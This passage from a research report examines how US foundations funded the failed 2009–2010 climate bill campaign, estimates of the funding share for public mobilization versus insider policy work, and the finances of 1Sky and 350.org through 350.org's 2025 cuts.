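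The campaign also tried to reach the public. In 2008 Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection announced a three-year, $300 million effort (about $450 million in 2025 dollars), whose most visible part was a series of television advertisements. The $300 million was a target that depended on further fundraising, so it cannot be added to what other groups spent. Clean Energy Works, a coalition formed in 2009, put organizers into states whose senators were undecided. 1Sky, which had its own local organizers, also pressed for a climate law.

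This field work counts as mobilization as defined here, so the campaign did not rely on insiders alone. But the organizers had little influence over the bill they were asking people to support. USCAP and the House sponsors had settled its main terms before most of the field staff started, and the organizers' job was to get constituents to call their senators about it.

ClimateWorks and the Hewlett, Packard, Energy and Sea Change foundations made major grants to national environmental organizations and policy institutes for the campaign. ClimateWorks' annual report puts its total investment in the United States at $40.8 million in 2009 and $34.9 million in 2010, or about $76 million over the two years (some $110 million in 2025 dollars). This is a rough upper limit on ClimateWorks' own contribution to the campaign, because the total also covers work on power plants, vehicles and buildings.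 It does not include grants that the other foundations made directly.

The bill failed in the Senate, where it needed 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. John Kerry, Joseph Lieberman and the Republican Lindsey Graham tried to negotiate a version that could pass. BP America, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left USCAP in February 2010, and Graham withdrew from the talks in April. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, announced he did not have the votes, and the bill never came to the floor. Even before the defeat, critics whom Nisbet cites had accused climate funders of "group think."

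### Climate budgets at their most elite-led

ClimateWorks had promised to fund work where it could cut the most emissions, but it spent more in the United States than that criterion alone would have justified.

| ClimateWorks investment, in millions of dollars | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.3 | 40.8 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| China | 12.4 | 25.4 | 27.6 | 32.1 |
| European Union | 8.0 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 16.1 |
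| India | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 8.1 |

Over these four years the United States received about one and a half times as much funding as China, although China had more than twice the potential to reduce emissions. *Design to Win* had allowed for this by advising funders to support carbon pricing wherever "national and international politics demand". American climate organizations could therefore get money unusually easily in 2009 and 2010 if they worked on policies the funders had chosen.

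On the 2011 grant list, a year after the defeat, the largest US grant outside the Energy Foundation's was $6.8 million to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The Green Tech Action Fund received $740,000 to defend federal authority over greenhouse gases and to support a renewable energy ballot initiative in Michigan. The initiative needed voters, but no other US grant on the list had the stated purpose of turning out the public.

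However, the Energy Foundation passed on much of its money, and ClimateWorks's accounts do not list the final recipients. Some of that money may have paid for organizers, since the Energy Foundation had funded grassroots groups in the 1990s.

Gayle Peterson, who wrote a case study of ClimateWorks for Hewlett and Packard, called it "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". ClimateWorks had also invested heavily in the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, which ended without a binding treaty. But the federal law and the treaty were only part of its work. Hewlett, its largest donor, commissioned a review that credited ClimateWorks and its affiliates with contributing to policies that would cut annual emissions by about 3 billion tons in 2020 if governments carried them out fully. Its staff told GiveWell that their own impact was hard to determine because many others also worked for those policies.

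By 2013 they thought Congress was unlikely to pass a comprehensive climate law, and they said climate funders were instead backing work in the states, in other countries and with federal regulators. Funders had also begun supporting farmers, ranchers, religious groups and public health organizations, which the Rockefeller Brothers Fund had sought out in 2005.

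## Studies of how climate money was split between policy work and mobilization

After the climate bill failed in 2010, several researchers asked whether foundations had put too little money into organizing the public. Estimates from their data of the share of funding that went to mobilization can range from 3% to 74%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

### What the grant records contain

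*Climate Shift* (Nisbet 2011) gave the first detailed count after the defeat. Matthew Nisbet, then a communication scholar at American University, examined 1,248 grants, worth about $368 million, that nine foundations made between 2008 and 2010. The nine included Hewlett, Packard, the Energy Foundation and ClimateWorks, and all had either paid for *Design to Win* or aligned their giving with it. He excluded the foundations' large block grants to ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation from this total to avoid double counting, and sorted the remaining grants by their published descriptions.

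Grants worth more than $32 million, or about 9% of the total, involved some public education or mobilization. Grants that involved educating policymakers totaled $43 million (12%), and those that involved policy or economic analysis totaled $49 million (13%). Programs with an explicit focus on social justice or equity received $450,000.

These percentages overlap because a grant that fell into several categories was counted at full value in each. Nisbet gives the example of a $270,000 grant to a group in the Pacific Northwest that certifies green buildings. It paid for a national conference, a report on water policy and promotion of the certification system. He coded it as public education, among other things, although hardly any of it would count as mobilization. The $32 million therefore probably overstates how much of the grants it covers went to organizing. But about $46 million more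 went to grants that included general program support, some of which may have paid for organizers. Only four of the nine foundations had published their 2010 grants when Nisbet collected the data, and he estimated that the full total was above $560 million.

Nisbet's 2018 paper covers 2,502 US grants, worth $557 million, that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. He assigned each grant to one main focus, so the shares add up to 100%. Communication, media and mobilization received 27%, or $151 million.

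Much of that 27% had little to do with organizing. The Skoll Global Threats Fund gave $20 million to Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection for strategic communication, the Energy Foundation spent $14.5 million on public education about renewable energy, and about $12 million supported climate journalism. Nisbet lists grants for "public mobilization, activism, organizing" separately under climate change, renewable energy, fracking and the fossil fuel industry. These grants total about $43.5 million, or 8% of all the grants.

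Most of this $43.5 million went to established organizations. MacArthur gave $10 million to the Nature Conservancy to mobilize voters, and Hewlett and the Energy Foundation gave about $16 million to the Partnership Project, through which large environmental groups coordinate their campaigns. The remaining $17 million is 3% of the total. Grants specifically for fossil fuel divestment came to $1.3 million over the five years, and grants to oppose the Keystone XL pipeline and similar projects came to $155,000. At the time, 350.org and its allies were drawing crowds to rallies for both causes.

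Nisbet notes that such campaigns may also have received money under broader headings, from other foundations or from individuals. For example, three foundations gave $9.5 million to the New Venture Fund, an intermediary, to pass on to a network of groups opposing fossil fuels. The Wallace Global Fund supplied most of the divestment money, but its records were available only up to 2013. Nisbet also excluded the Sea Change Foundation, a major climate funder, because it published too little about its grants. The data also leave out individual donors. The largest was probably the billionaire Tom Steyer, who spent about $150 million over successive elections to mobilize climate voters for Democrats. That is nearly as much as the 19 foundations gave for communication, media and mobilization combined.

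A broader study, *Cultivating the Grassroots* (2012), covered environmental grants of $10,000 or more from a matched set of 880 large foundations between 2007 and 2009. Sarah Hansen, a former director of the Environmental Grantmakers Association, wrote the study, and the National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy, a watchdog group that presses foundations to give more to disadvantaged communities, published it. Hansen found that 15% of the money was meant to benefit marginalized communities and 11% supported "social justice" strategies.

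Hansen uses the 11% as a proxy for policy advocacy and community organizing on behalf of the people who are worst off, though it is sometimes mistaken for the share that went to grassroots organizing. It would include a lawyer who lobbies for poor tenants but probably not a rally of college students for a climate law. Her data cover wildlife, land and water as well as climate.

Hansen also reports that groups with budgets above $5 million made up 2% of environmental charities in 2009 and received half of all contributions. The money was concentrated, but a group's size is a weak guide to its methods, since the Sierra Club is very large and also relies on its members more than most groups do. Nisbet's 2018 claim that 20 organizations received more than half of the money needs some care, because the $230 million he lists for them is 41% of his total.

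### How the definition changes the share

Hansen also reports a survey of 196 members of the Environmental Grantmakers Association in which 74% of climate dollars in 2009 went to a category that combined advocacy, organizing, movement building, education and public policy. A foundation that funded only Washington lobbyists and economists could have had all its spending counted in this category. Hansen recommends that funders give at least 25% of their money to "grassroots advocacy, organizing and civic engagement". Neither the 11% nor the 74% figure measures that spending, so a funder could not use them to tell how far it was from the target.

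No study isolates the cost of field organizing, but the 2009 campaign allows a rough estimate. Nisbet reports that the coalition Clean Energy Works had 45 staff members and more than 200 field organizers. At an assumed $60,000 a year each, 200 organizers would have cost $12 million, or about 3% of the $394 million that Nisbet estimates environmental groups spent on climate and energy in 2009.

The same $12 million is a larger share of the cost of the campaign alone. In *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, Guber (2020) writes that by some estimates environmental groups spent nearly $100 million on the campaign, including on lobbyists and grassroots organizers. Field organizing would then be about 12% of the total. The $100 million figure is uncertain. An unnamed Obama administration official used the same round number in July 2010 while complaining that the groups had not won over a single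 Republican.

| What counts | Money covered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Energy Works field organizers, at an assumed $60,000 each | Environmental groups' climate and energy spending, 2009 (Nisbet) | 3% |
| Mobilization grants, excluding the Nature Conservancy and the Partnership Project | 19 foundations, 2011–2015 (Nisbet) | 3% |
| All grants mainly for mobilization | 19 foundations, 2011–2015 (Nisbet) | 8% |
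| Grants with any public education or mobilization | Nine foundations, 2008–2010 (Nisbet) | 9% |
| "Social justice" strategies | All environmental grants, 2007–2009 (Hansen) | 11% |
| Grants to benefit marginalized communities | All environmental grants, 2007–2009 (Hansen) | 15% |
| All communication, media and mobilization | 19 foundations, 2011–2015 (Nisbet) | 27% |
| Advocacy, organizing, education and public policy combined | Climate grants by surveyed foundations, 2009 (Hansen) | 74% |

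The 8% figure comes closest to mobilization as defined here, but it is probably too low. Nisbet classified many grants by subject, such as clean energy or coal, and a grant "to promote clean energy" could pay for a lobbyist or an organizer. The coal grants affect the estimate most. The 19 foundations gave $42 million to oppose coal, mostly to the Sierra Club, whose campaign employed both lawyers and local organizers. Counting all of that as mobilization would raise the share to 15%. The true share for these foundations is therefore likely between 8% and 15%, unless organizers also received much of the clean energy money.

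It is also hard to tell whether foundations changed their priorities after 2010. Nisbet concludes that they responded to calls for more mobilization. The 9% figure from before the defeat includes public education, unlike the 8% figure from after it. Adding public education to the later figure gives about 11%, which would be a small increase, but the two studies cover different foundations and count grants differently.

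Delfin and Tang, whose 2007 study Nisbet cites, analyzed grants from the Energy Foundation, Packard, Hewlett and others. They found support for local activists as well as centrist national organizations, and thought the usual criticism that foundations ignored grassroots groups was too sweeping. This fits the Texas case, in which the Energy Foundation funded both kinds of group. But a foundation can support many grassroots groups and still spend most of its money elsewhere, because grassroots grants tend to be small.

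### Whether more organizing would have saved the bill

Hansen thinks that more spending on mobilization could have changed the outcome of the bill. She argues that advocates chose a complicated policy and did little to explain it, and that many people who lived near power plants opposed it because they feared the plants would buy permits and go on polluting. If advocates had worked with these communities from the start, she writes, they might have built public pressure or learned that they needed a different policy.

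Bartosiewicz and Miley, two journalists who interviewed most of the participants for *The Too Polite Revolution* (2013), trace the problem to environmental groups' earlier decision to bring industry into the negotiations instead of confronting it, which meant accepting a compromise. The groups chose this approach because fossil fuel companies had helped defeat all three cap-and-trade bills that reached a Senate vote between 2003 and 2008. The interviews are good evidence of how the leaders reasoned, but weaker evidence that confrontation would have worked, since nobody tried it on a comparable scale.

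*Naming the Problem* (2013), by the political scientist Theda Skocpol, compares the climate campaign with the campaign for health reform. Both bills came before the same Congress under the same president, but only health reform became law, in 2010. Health reformers had invested in Health Care for America Now, a coalition that organized supporters in the states and pushed from the left. Climate reformers had put their effort into bargaining with companies and into advertising.

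Skocpol's comparison of the climate bill with health care reform is most useful against the claim that the recession doomed the climate bill. Americans did put jobs first in 2009, and Nisbet's *Climate Shift* attributes much of the decline in public concern about climate change to unemployment. But Skocpol points out that health care also fell as a public priority, and Congress still passed that law. She finds environmental leaders' explanations contradictory, since some told her the economy had made success impossible, while others said they would have won if Obama had made climate his first priority.

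The comparison is less convincing as evidence for organizing because the two bills differed in other ways. The White House gave health reform priority, as the environmental leaders complained. Senate Democrats were also more united on health reform, and passed their bill in December 2009 with exactly 60 votes, all from their own side. They were divided by region on climate because senators from states with coal mines or coal-fired power plants feared higher energy prices, so advocates needed Republican votes to replace the Democrats they would lose.

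Skocpol calls the defeat "quite unsurprising" in one respect, because of the 60-vote rule and the regional split among Democrats. She also emphasizes that Republicans had been moving to the right on the environment for years. In the end, no Republican senator would support any version of the bill, including John McCain, who had sponsored earlier ones.

The opposition's success is part of the case for organizing. In the summer of 2009, activists from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, confronted members of Congress at local meetings over health care and climate. Skocpol and a colleague counted about 900 local Tea Party groups. The groups had help from wealthy donors and national advocacy organizations, but they also had large numbers of people who showed up. Climate advocates responded by hastily setting up a national "war room" and a public relations campaign.

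However, the Tea Party had leverage that climate groups could not easily copy. In Skocpol's account, opponents of the bill had influence inside the Republican Party, which could block legislation, so they did not need to persuade the average voter. Republican senators had reason to fear losing a primary to a more conservative challenger. Climate supporters, most of whom were Democrats, had little say in those primaries. They might have put more pressure on wavering Democrats, but that alone would not have produced 60 votes.

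The campaign against Proposition 23, a California ballot measure in November 2010, shows what a well-funded effort could do under better conditions. Oil companies backed the measure, which would have suspended the state's climate law. Its opponents recruited 3,200 volunteers, generated 2.8 million phone calls and ran a large get-out-the-vote operation. They won by 61% to 39%. But according to Nisbet, they also raised at least $25 million against $10.6 million for the other side, and they needed only a majority of voters in a state that already had a climate law. The campaign is evidence that environmental donors would pay for mobilization when they saw a clear use for it, though the effect of the volunteers cannot be separated from that of the television advertisements.

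Skocpol argues that insider bargaining cannot succeed by itself in such a polarized system, and that advocates need organizations across the country before they negotiate. She does not claim that organizers could have rescued the bill in its final months. Her argument is more plausible than the claim that foundations lost the vote by underfunding organizers. Still, the failure of the insider approach does not show that a broader one would have succeeded. A better test would compare how the positions of similar senators changed in states with many paid organizers and states with few. That would be difficult, because the campaign sent its organizers to states where it already expected a close contest.

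### Whether opponents outspent environmental groups

Many environmental leaders blamed their opponents' money. Nisbet disputed this in 2011, estimating that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009 while conservative groups and industry associations spent $259 million. He suggested that the campaign for cap and trade might have been the best-financed political cause in American history.

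Critics attacked the estimate immediately. Romm (2011) called the report "error-riddled" and argued that its own data showed environmental groups far behind in the areas that mattered most. He blogged at the Center for American Progress, a think tank that had backed the bill.

The $259 million depends on rough assumptions. Few of the opposing organizations reported what they spent on climate, so Nisbet assigned each a percentage of its program spending after reading its annual report, website and tax return. Most conservative think tanks got 10%. The US Chamber of Commerce got 25%, since it was also fighting health reform, and the American Petroleum Institute got 50%. Doubling only the last two percentages would add $149 million and put the opponents ahead, at $409 million. It could be argued that all of the Petroleum Institute's work counts as "climate change and energy", since it represents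 the oil industry, but Nisbet notes that it also worked on taxes and labor rules and that some of its members supported the bill.

His figures for environmental groups are firmer because several reported their climate spending, but they include guesses. For example, he counted 10% of program spending by the World Wildlife Fund, which works in many countries, as climate spending. The comparison also leaves out spending by individual companies on either side.

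For mobilization, the legal status of the money may matter more than the total. A large 501(c)(3) charity could generally spend up to $1 million a year on lobbying, including at most $250,000 on appeals to the public about a bill. Only 19% of the environmental groups' climate spending, or about $75 million, came from 501(c)(4) organizations, which did not face these limits. Among the bill's opponents, 85% of spending, or about $220 million, was free of such limits, and nearly all of it came from industry associations. Opponents therefore had about three times as much money that they could use without these limits to mobilize the public against the bill.

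Opponents of the climate bill also spent more on advertising. The Alliance for Climate Protection spent $34 million on it in 2009, about a third of what Gore had planned for each year. The Alliance and three other environmental groups spent a total of $48 million, while the Chamber of Commerce, the Petroleum Institute and three other opponents spent $167 million. Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011) adds advertising by ExxonMobil, Shell and Chevron, which brings the ratio to almost five to one. But the oil company figures are for 2010, Shell supported the bill, and much of the Chamber's advertising was about health care. The opponents probably still spent more on climate advertising, though by less than these figures imply.

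Lobbying is harder to judge. Nisbet found that supporters of the bill spent $229 million on lobbying across all issues in 2009, while prominent opponents spent $272 million. Environmental organizations and their close allies accounted for only $13 million of the supporters' total, and most of the rest came from companies such as General Electric. The Center for Progressive Reform objected that companies like BP and Bank of America may not have used their lobbying budgets only for climate. Nisbet had already cautioned that the totals showed each side's capacity for influence, not its spending on the bill. Even as a measure of capacity, they overstate the supporters' strength, since $34 million of their total came from BP and ConocoPhillips, which soon left the coalition.

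The sociologist Robert Brulle found a larger figure for the opposition. He studied 91 think tanks, advocacy organizations and trade associations that opposed action on climate change, and found that they took in just under $1 billion a year, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Climate Solutions Big Bet 2018 Annual Report*. This is their income for all purposes, and many of them worked mainly on taxes, health care or foreign policy, so it is not comparable with what environmental groups spent on climate alone.

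The opponents on Nisbet's list had a total income of $907 million in 2009, close to Brulle's figure, but he attributed only $259 million of their spending to climate and energy. The environmental groups on his list had a total income of $1.7 billion. Brulle's work is better evidence of the opposition's size and persistence than of its spending on any one bill.

Pielke (2011), who had reviewed Nisbet's report before publication, thought the argument over who spent more was less interesting than what environmental groups had bought with their money. Research on lobbying partly supports this view. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues studied nearly 100 policy issues and found that coalitions with less money were no more likely to lose. Opponents of a bill also have an easier task, because they need to stop it only once.

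### Climate giving after 2015

Total climate giving grew quickly in the following years, but estimates differ widely. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* puts it at $600 million to $1.2 billion a year and says nobody can know the precise amount. The article also criticizes foundations for failing to build popular support.

*Grant Makers Urged to Stay Focused on Climate Change*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that many national foundations turned from federal policy toward building movements after Donald Trump's election in 2016. It cites a ClimateWorks estimate of $1.6 billion in climate giving for 2019, nearly double the 2015 amount. That total does not show how much organizers received, but if 8% went to mobilization, the share in Nisbet's US data for 2011 to 2015, they would have had about $130 million. Organizers could therefore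 have received almost twice as much as in 2015 even if foundations had not changed their priorities.

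## Step It Up, 1Sky and the first budgets of 350.org

In January 2007, seven months before *Design to Win*, Bill McKibben and six recent Middlebury graduates launched Step It Up, a national day of climate rallies on 14 April. GOOD's *Students of Change* names the graduates, who were in their early twenties, as May Boeve, Jamie Henn, Phil Aroneanu, Jon Warnow, Will Bates and Jeremy Osborn. They wanted Congress to cut carbon emissions by 80% by 2050, and they hoped for 100 events. More than 1,400 took place across all 50 states, according to Schlickeisen's *Step It Up campaign leads national demonstration* in the college newspaper.

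The campaign began "with no money or staff", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Rallying the masses in support of the Earth* (2007). That may be true of January, but the organizers soon had a two-room storefront in Burlington, Vermont, and support from the National Wildlife Federation and the Natural Resources Defense Council, according to a news story reproduced on the blog The Green Skeptic (2007). They had also practiced on a smaller scale in November 2006, when more than 500 people joined actions at 30 places around Vermont. Seven Days, a Vermont weekly, counted over 550 planned events in 47 states within about a month of the launch.

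A second day of action followed in November 2007. McClelland and Rizga reported in The Nation that supporters sent 14,000 messages to members of Congress and presidential candidates, 80 of whom responded by issuing a statement, sending a representative or attending an event. Step It Up seems not to have published its own budget or salaries. By March 2008 it had a fiscal sponsor, the Sustainable Markets Foundation in New York.

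That year McKibben and the graduates founded 350.org to organize internationally. They named it after 350 parts per million, which some scientists considered the highest safe concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

### 1Sky and the Rockefeller grants

1Sky, by contrast, grew out of retreats that climate advocates held in 2007, including one in July at the Pocantico Center, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's conference center. Specialists in branding and advertising helped the participants choose a name and plan the campaign. In December the Fund pledged $1 million over two years (about $1.5 million in 2025 dollars).

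Northrop and Bailey write that the grant was meant to "activate grassroots support for federal climate policy". 1Sky also hoped to bring together businesses, religious groups, young people and others. Northrop and Bailey judge that 1Sky succeeded only "in some respects", because member groups found it hard to coordinate with each other while building up their own organizations. Bailey had an interest in this judgment, since she sat on 1Sky's board.

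*Rockefellers' 1Sky Unveils the New 350.org* (Morningstar, 2011) has the most detailed list of early grants. Morningstar is openly hostile to both groups, but she gives the date and amount of each grant and quotes at length from the annual reports of the Rockefeller Family Fund, a separate foundation that was 1Sky's fiscal sponsor. The table totals the grants from the two Rockefeller funds.

| Year of award | 350.org | 1Sky |
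|---|---|---|
| 2007 | none listed | $1,000,000 |
| 2008 | $140,000 | $265,000 |
| 2009 | $175,000 | $865,000 |
| 2010 | $100,000 | none listed |
| Total | $415,000 | $2,130,000 |

Morningstar lists another $225,000 under 350.org, but those grants went to the Sustainable Markets Foundation for "accountability" projects that may have been unrelated to 350.org. Including them would raise 350.org's total by more than half. The $1 million pledge also passed through the Rockefeller Family Fund, so adding up both funds' accounts would count it twice.

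The Rockefeller funds gave 1Sky five times as much as they gave 350.org, which suggests they prioritized passing a federal law over a global day of action. The grants to 350.org were typical in size for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, whose average climate and conservation grant rose from $81,000 in 2005 to $125,000 in 2010.

### Checking the 2009 revenues

Morningstar also puts 2009 revenue at $1,661,440 for 350.org and $3,425,549 for 1Sky, crediting both numbers to Nisbet's *Climate Shift* project. Partisan and hostile websites repeat the figures. The 350.org figure is hard to check because 350.org probably filed no return of its own that year. The 1Sky figure can be compared only indirectly with tax records.

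350.org now files under a taxpayer number that received charitable status in June 2008, according to Holdings' *350 Org*, a directory entry. That number probably belonged to 1Sky before the two groups merged. 1Sky gained charitable status in 2008 and became independent of its sponsor on 1 October, the first day of the fiscal year used in the returns filed under that number. Grants for 350.org were still going to the Sustainable Markets Foundation in June 2010. Lobbying costs on the returns peaked at about $105,000 in the year to September 2010, when 1Sky was pressing the Senate for a climate law.

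ProPublica's *350 Org*, a database of the group's returns, has extracted figures only from fiscal year 2011 onward. But the 2012 return, which Siviq's *350Org* reproduces, lists contributions for the four previous years and the maximum that the organization could have spent on lobbying in each year since 2009. These maximums make it possible to work out total spending, because the law sets each one at 20% of the first $500,000 that a charity spends on its mission, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest.

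The limit for 2009 was $282,706. The first $1.5 million of spending accounts for $225,000 of it, and the remaining $57,706 is 5% of about $1.15 million. Total spending was therefore about $2.65 million. The same calculation for 2011 and 2012 gives totals within $10 of the spending the organization reported.

| Year to 30 September | Contributions | Spending | Staff costs | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
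| 2008 | $1.64 million | not listed | not listed | probably 1Sky |
| 2009 | $1.93 million | about $2.65 million | not listed | probably 1Sky |
| 2010 | $1.40 million | about $2.19 million | not listed | probably 1Sky |
| 2011 | $3.01 million | $2.15 million | $0.81 million | 1Sky, then the merged group |
| 2012 | $3.61 million | $2.87 million | $0.83 million | 350.org after the merger |

The $1.93 million in contributions for 2009 is well below 1Sky's reported revenue of $3.43 million. The list of contributions may be incomplete, since charities can leave unusually large grants off it. Working backward from the organization's net assets in 2011 implies that it held about $2.9 million in September 2008, more than the $1.64 million in contributions it had listed by then. If it took in $3.43 million in 2009, the 2008 figure falls to a more plausible $1.4 million. The merger could also explain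 the discrepancy if it brought in assets that the return did not count as revenue. The 1Sky figure is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and the $1.66 million for 350.org remains untested.

### The merger and the first full year

In April 2011, nine months after the climate bill died in the Senate, 1Sky and 350.org announced that they would merge under the name 350.org. 1Sky had lost its main purpose, while 350.org had an international following and a goal that did not depend on Congress.

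Shortly before the merger, 1Sky claimed a team of 38, including 21 organizers in 26 states, and 4,230 volunteer "Climate Precinct Captains". Tax records suggest that few of the 38 were full-time employees. The 2012 return lists 25 employees for calendar year 2011, including 1Sky's staff from before the merger. Staff costs of about $810,000 would have averaged only $21,000 per person across 38 people. Some of the team were probably part-time, on contract or on the payroll of partner groups.

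In its first full fiscal year after the merger, 350.org spent $2.87 million (about $4 million in 2025 dollars). It spent $1.88 million (65%) on its field program, $364,000 on its web program, $225,000 on communications and $66,000 on policy. Mobilization took most of the budget whether or not it includes the communications staff. Under $18,000 of the spending counted as lobbying for tax purposes. 350.org's sister 501(c)(4) spent about $60,000, according to ProPublica's *350 Org Action Fund*.

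Pay was low. Boeve, the executive director, received about $36,000 including benefits, or roughly $50,000 in 2025 dollars. 350.org probably paid more people than its payroll shows, because it spent $988,000 on consultants, more than it spent on its own employees. Some of these consultants may have been organizers abroad, since 350.org worked in many countries. One contractor, the public relations firm Fenton Communications, received $171,000 for marketing.

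### How a small staff produced 5,200 events

On 24 October 2009, six weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, people held 5,200 events in 181 countries under the 350 banner, according to *A Number Heard Round the World* (McKibben, 2009). HuffPost's *350 Global Day of Action* implies that 350.org had a staff of about a dozen, who worked partly from temporary offices in Manhattan.

350.org extended Step It Up's method. It set the date and asked only that each event display the number 350. Participants could hold whatever event suited the place, such as a march, a church service or a photograph on a beach. Organizers registered their events online, and a public map showed them to people nearby. Afterward they sent in photographs, which let a gathering of twenty people contribute to the worldwide event.

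This removed most of the work that usually requires paid organizers. In an ordinary field campaign, an organizer recruits volunteers in one area, trains them and helps plan each event. 350.org's staff supplied materials and answered questions, and local volunteers did the rest. Warnow, its digital director, said such a small staff could not have run a centralized program, according to SEARCA's *The social strategy that is super sizing the climate movement*.

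Staff members divided the world by region. Aroneanu told HuffPost that they started with a handful of foreign contacts from earlier UN conferences and worked through Skype, online chat and text messages. They also depended on partner groups with members of their own. Climate Action Network's *350 Global Day of Climate Action on October 24th* (2009), a notice from the international network that 350.org belonged to, credits the day to "close collaboration with a large number of partners".

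Once the system existed, another action cost 350.org almost nothing. *A Day Built Around a Data Point Goes Viral* (Fischer, 2009) reported that people had registered 4,227 actions in 170 countries by the Thursday before the event. If that count and McKibben's are comparable, people added nearly 1,000 more in the last two days, far too many for a dozen people to have arranged individually.

By Fischer's count, about 1,500 of the planned events were in the United States, hardly more than Step It Up had managed in April 2007 without an established organization. The additional money and staff therefore seem to have mostly helped spread the method to other countries.

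A rough cost per event starts from the reported 2009 revenue, for lack of a spending figure.

| | Calculation | Per event |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $1,661,440 ÷ 5,200 | about $320 ($480 in 2025 dollars) |
| Staff | 12 ÷ 5,200 | one employee per 433 events |
| Staff time | 12 × 2,000 hours ÷ 5,200 | 4.6 hours |

The $320 figure attributes a whole year's revenue to a single day, so it probably overstates what 350.org itself spent, but it also leaves out what partner groups and local organizers contributed. If each event took two volunteers ten hours apiece, volunteers contributed 104,000 hours, more than four times what the staff could have worked in the entire year. The calculation also counts a rally of thousands the same as a photograph of ten people, so it shows that a small budget can support a very large number of events, but not how much a large rally costs.

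### The dispute over foundation money

Critics have long used the early grants to challenge 350.org's image. Vivian Krause, a Canadian writer who traces American foundation grants to environmental campaigns, argues that money from the Rockefeller funds and other foundations contradicts 350.org's claim to be a grassroots movement. McKibben had called 350.org a "scruffy little outfit", which made it look as if the group was hiding the grants.

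Morningstar attacks the same funding from the left. She thinks foundations created 1Sky to contain the climate movement and steer it toward weak, market-friendly policies. She also says 350.org did not disclose its funders when asked for a full list in 2010, and offered only a phone call. If that is accurate, the group contributed to the suspicion, and most of its early income remains hard to trace. The Rockefeller grants in 2009 equaled only 11% of its reported revenue.

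350.org says its staff coordinated what volunteers organized. Boeve described herself to HuffPost as a coordinator, and McKibben compared the 2009 day of action to "a potluck supper". On this view, the early grants paid for a website, a small staff and communication among the volunteers.

These two accounts are partly about different things. Krause's point is about who paid the staff, and 350.org's is about who did the work. The number of events supports 350.org's point, since a dozen employees could not have put on 5,200 events by themselves. The timing of the grants also supports it. The first Rockefeller grant on Morningstar's list for Step It Up or 350.org dates from March 2008, eleven months after volunteers had held 1,400 rallies. By October 2009 the listed grants for 350.org totaled $240,000. The next one, for $75,000, came two weeks after the global day of action.

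The critics have a better case against 1Sky. Its largest early funder hosted the meeting that planned the campaign, and one of that funder's program officers sat on 1Sky's board. Rockefeller grants probably provided between a third and two-fifths of 1Sky's income up to September 2010. 1Sky did recruit volunteers, but for a federal strategy that foundations and established advocates had already chosen. Critics often add 1Sky's grants to those of 350.org, which attributes this arrangement to a group that started differently.

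The merged organization relied on large gifts. Its 2012 return counts the part of each private donor's contributions above about $232,000, which was 2% of the organization's total support from 2008 to 2012. That excess totaled $3.57 million, or 31% of all contributions over the five years. Large donors' full share was higher, because this figure excludes the first $232,000 from each of them and most gifts made through other public charities. But if the earlier returns are 1Sky's, much of this money went to 1Sky.

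There is little sign that the money made 350.org more moderate in the way channeling theory might predict. In the summer and fall of 2011, a few months after the merger, 350.org helped lead protests at the White House against the Keystone XL pipeline, which was to carry oil from Canada's tar sands. Police arrested Boeve and many others. But foundations had not necessarily lost their influence. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund had supported campaigns against tar sands oil since 2007, so in this case it wanted the same thing as the protesters.

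### Growth and the cuts of 2025

350.org's spending rose to $5.2 million in 2013 and $8.3 million in 2014. Just before the 2014 fiscal year ended, 350.org helped lead the People's Climate March in New York, which drew 400,000 people according to the group's history, *Our Impact*. The group also helped organize the global climate strikes of September 2019 and gave early support to the Sunrise Movement.

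Both mobilizations came at the end of a year in which 350.org spent much more than it took in, and its revenue jumped the following year.

| Year to 30 September | Revenue | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 (People's Climate March) | $5.8 million | $8.3 million |
| 2015 | $11.3 million | $8.9 million |
| 2019 (global climate strikes) | $15.0 million | $25.2 million |
| 2020 | $25.2 million | $19.4 million |

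Money seems to have both helped produce turnout and followed it. 350.org drew on its savings before each mobilization, then raised more afterward. But these are only two cases, and multi-year grants can distort a single year's revenue. Some of the 2019 deficit may have been spending covered by money that donors had pledged earlier for that year's work.

Growth also left 350.org with a large payroll. Its *2025 Annual Report* lists 164 permanent staff in 29 countries. Salaries and benefits cost $14.3 million in the year to September 2025, or 65% of spending, compared with 29% in 2012. Some of this increase may reflect a change from consultants to employees, but the larger share still made costs harder to cut quickly. Individuals supplied slightly more than half of 350.org's revenue, and foundations and other institutions most of the rest.

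350.org later drew down its reserves. Its audited accounts, the *Consolidated Financial Report* (2026), show income of $16.9 million and spending of $21.9 million in that year. Net assets fell from $9.7 million to $4.7 million, after also falling the year before. Excluding money that donors had restricted to particular purposes, 350.org had $3.1 million, including its emergency reserve. That was enough to operate for about seven weeks at that rate of spending.

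In November 2025, executive director Anne Jellema announced in *Time for Change* that 350.org would cut its global staff by about 30% and work in fewer countries. If the 164 staff in the annual report were counted before the cuts, about 115 would remain. 350.org also suspended its US programs and kept three staff in the country, according to Colman's *Green group 350.org suspends US operations* (2025). Colman quotes a letter in which Jellema blamed a 25% fall in income in the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years. Audited income fell 14% in 2025, so the 25% may include losses that 350.org expected in 2026.

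The layoffs surprised some local groups that had worked with the US staff. 350 Seattle's *Response to 350.org Suspending U.S. Operations* (2025) calls the decision shocking and describes an abrupt end to decade-long partnerships. But 350 Seattle is a separate legal entity that raises its own money, and it kept recruiting volunteers for its campaigns in the Washington state legislature.

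## Bloomberg's money and the Beyond Coal campaign

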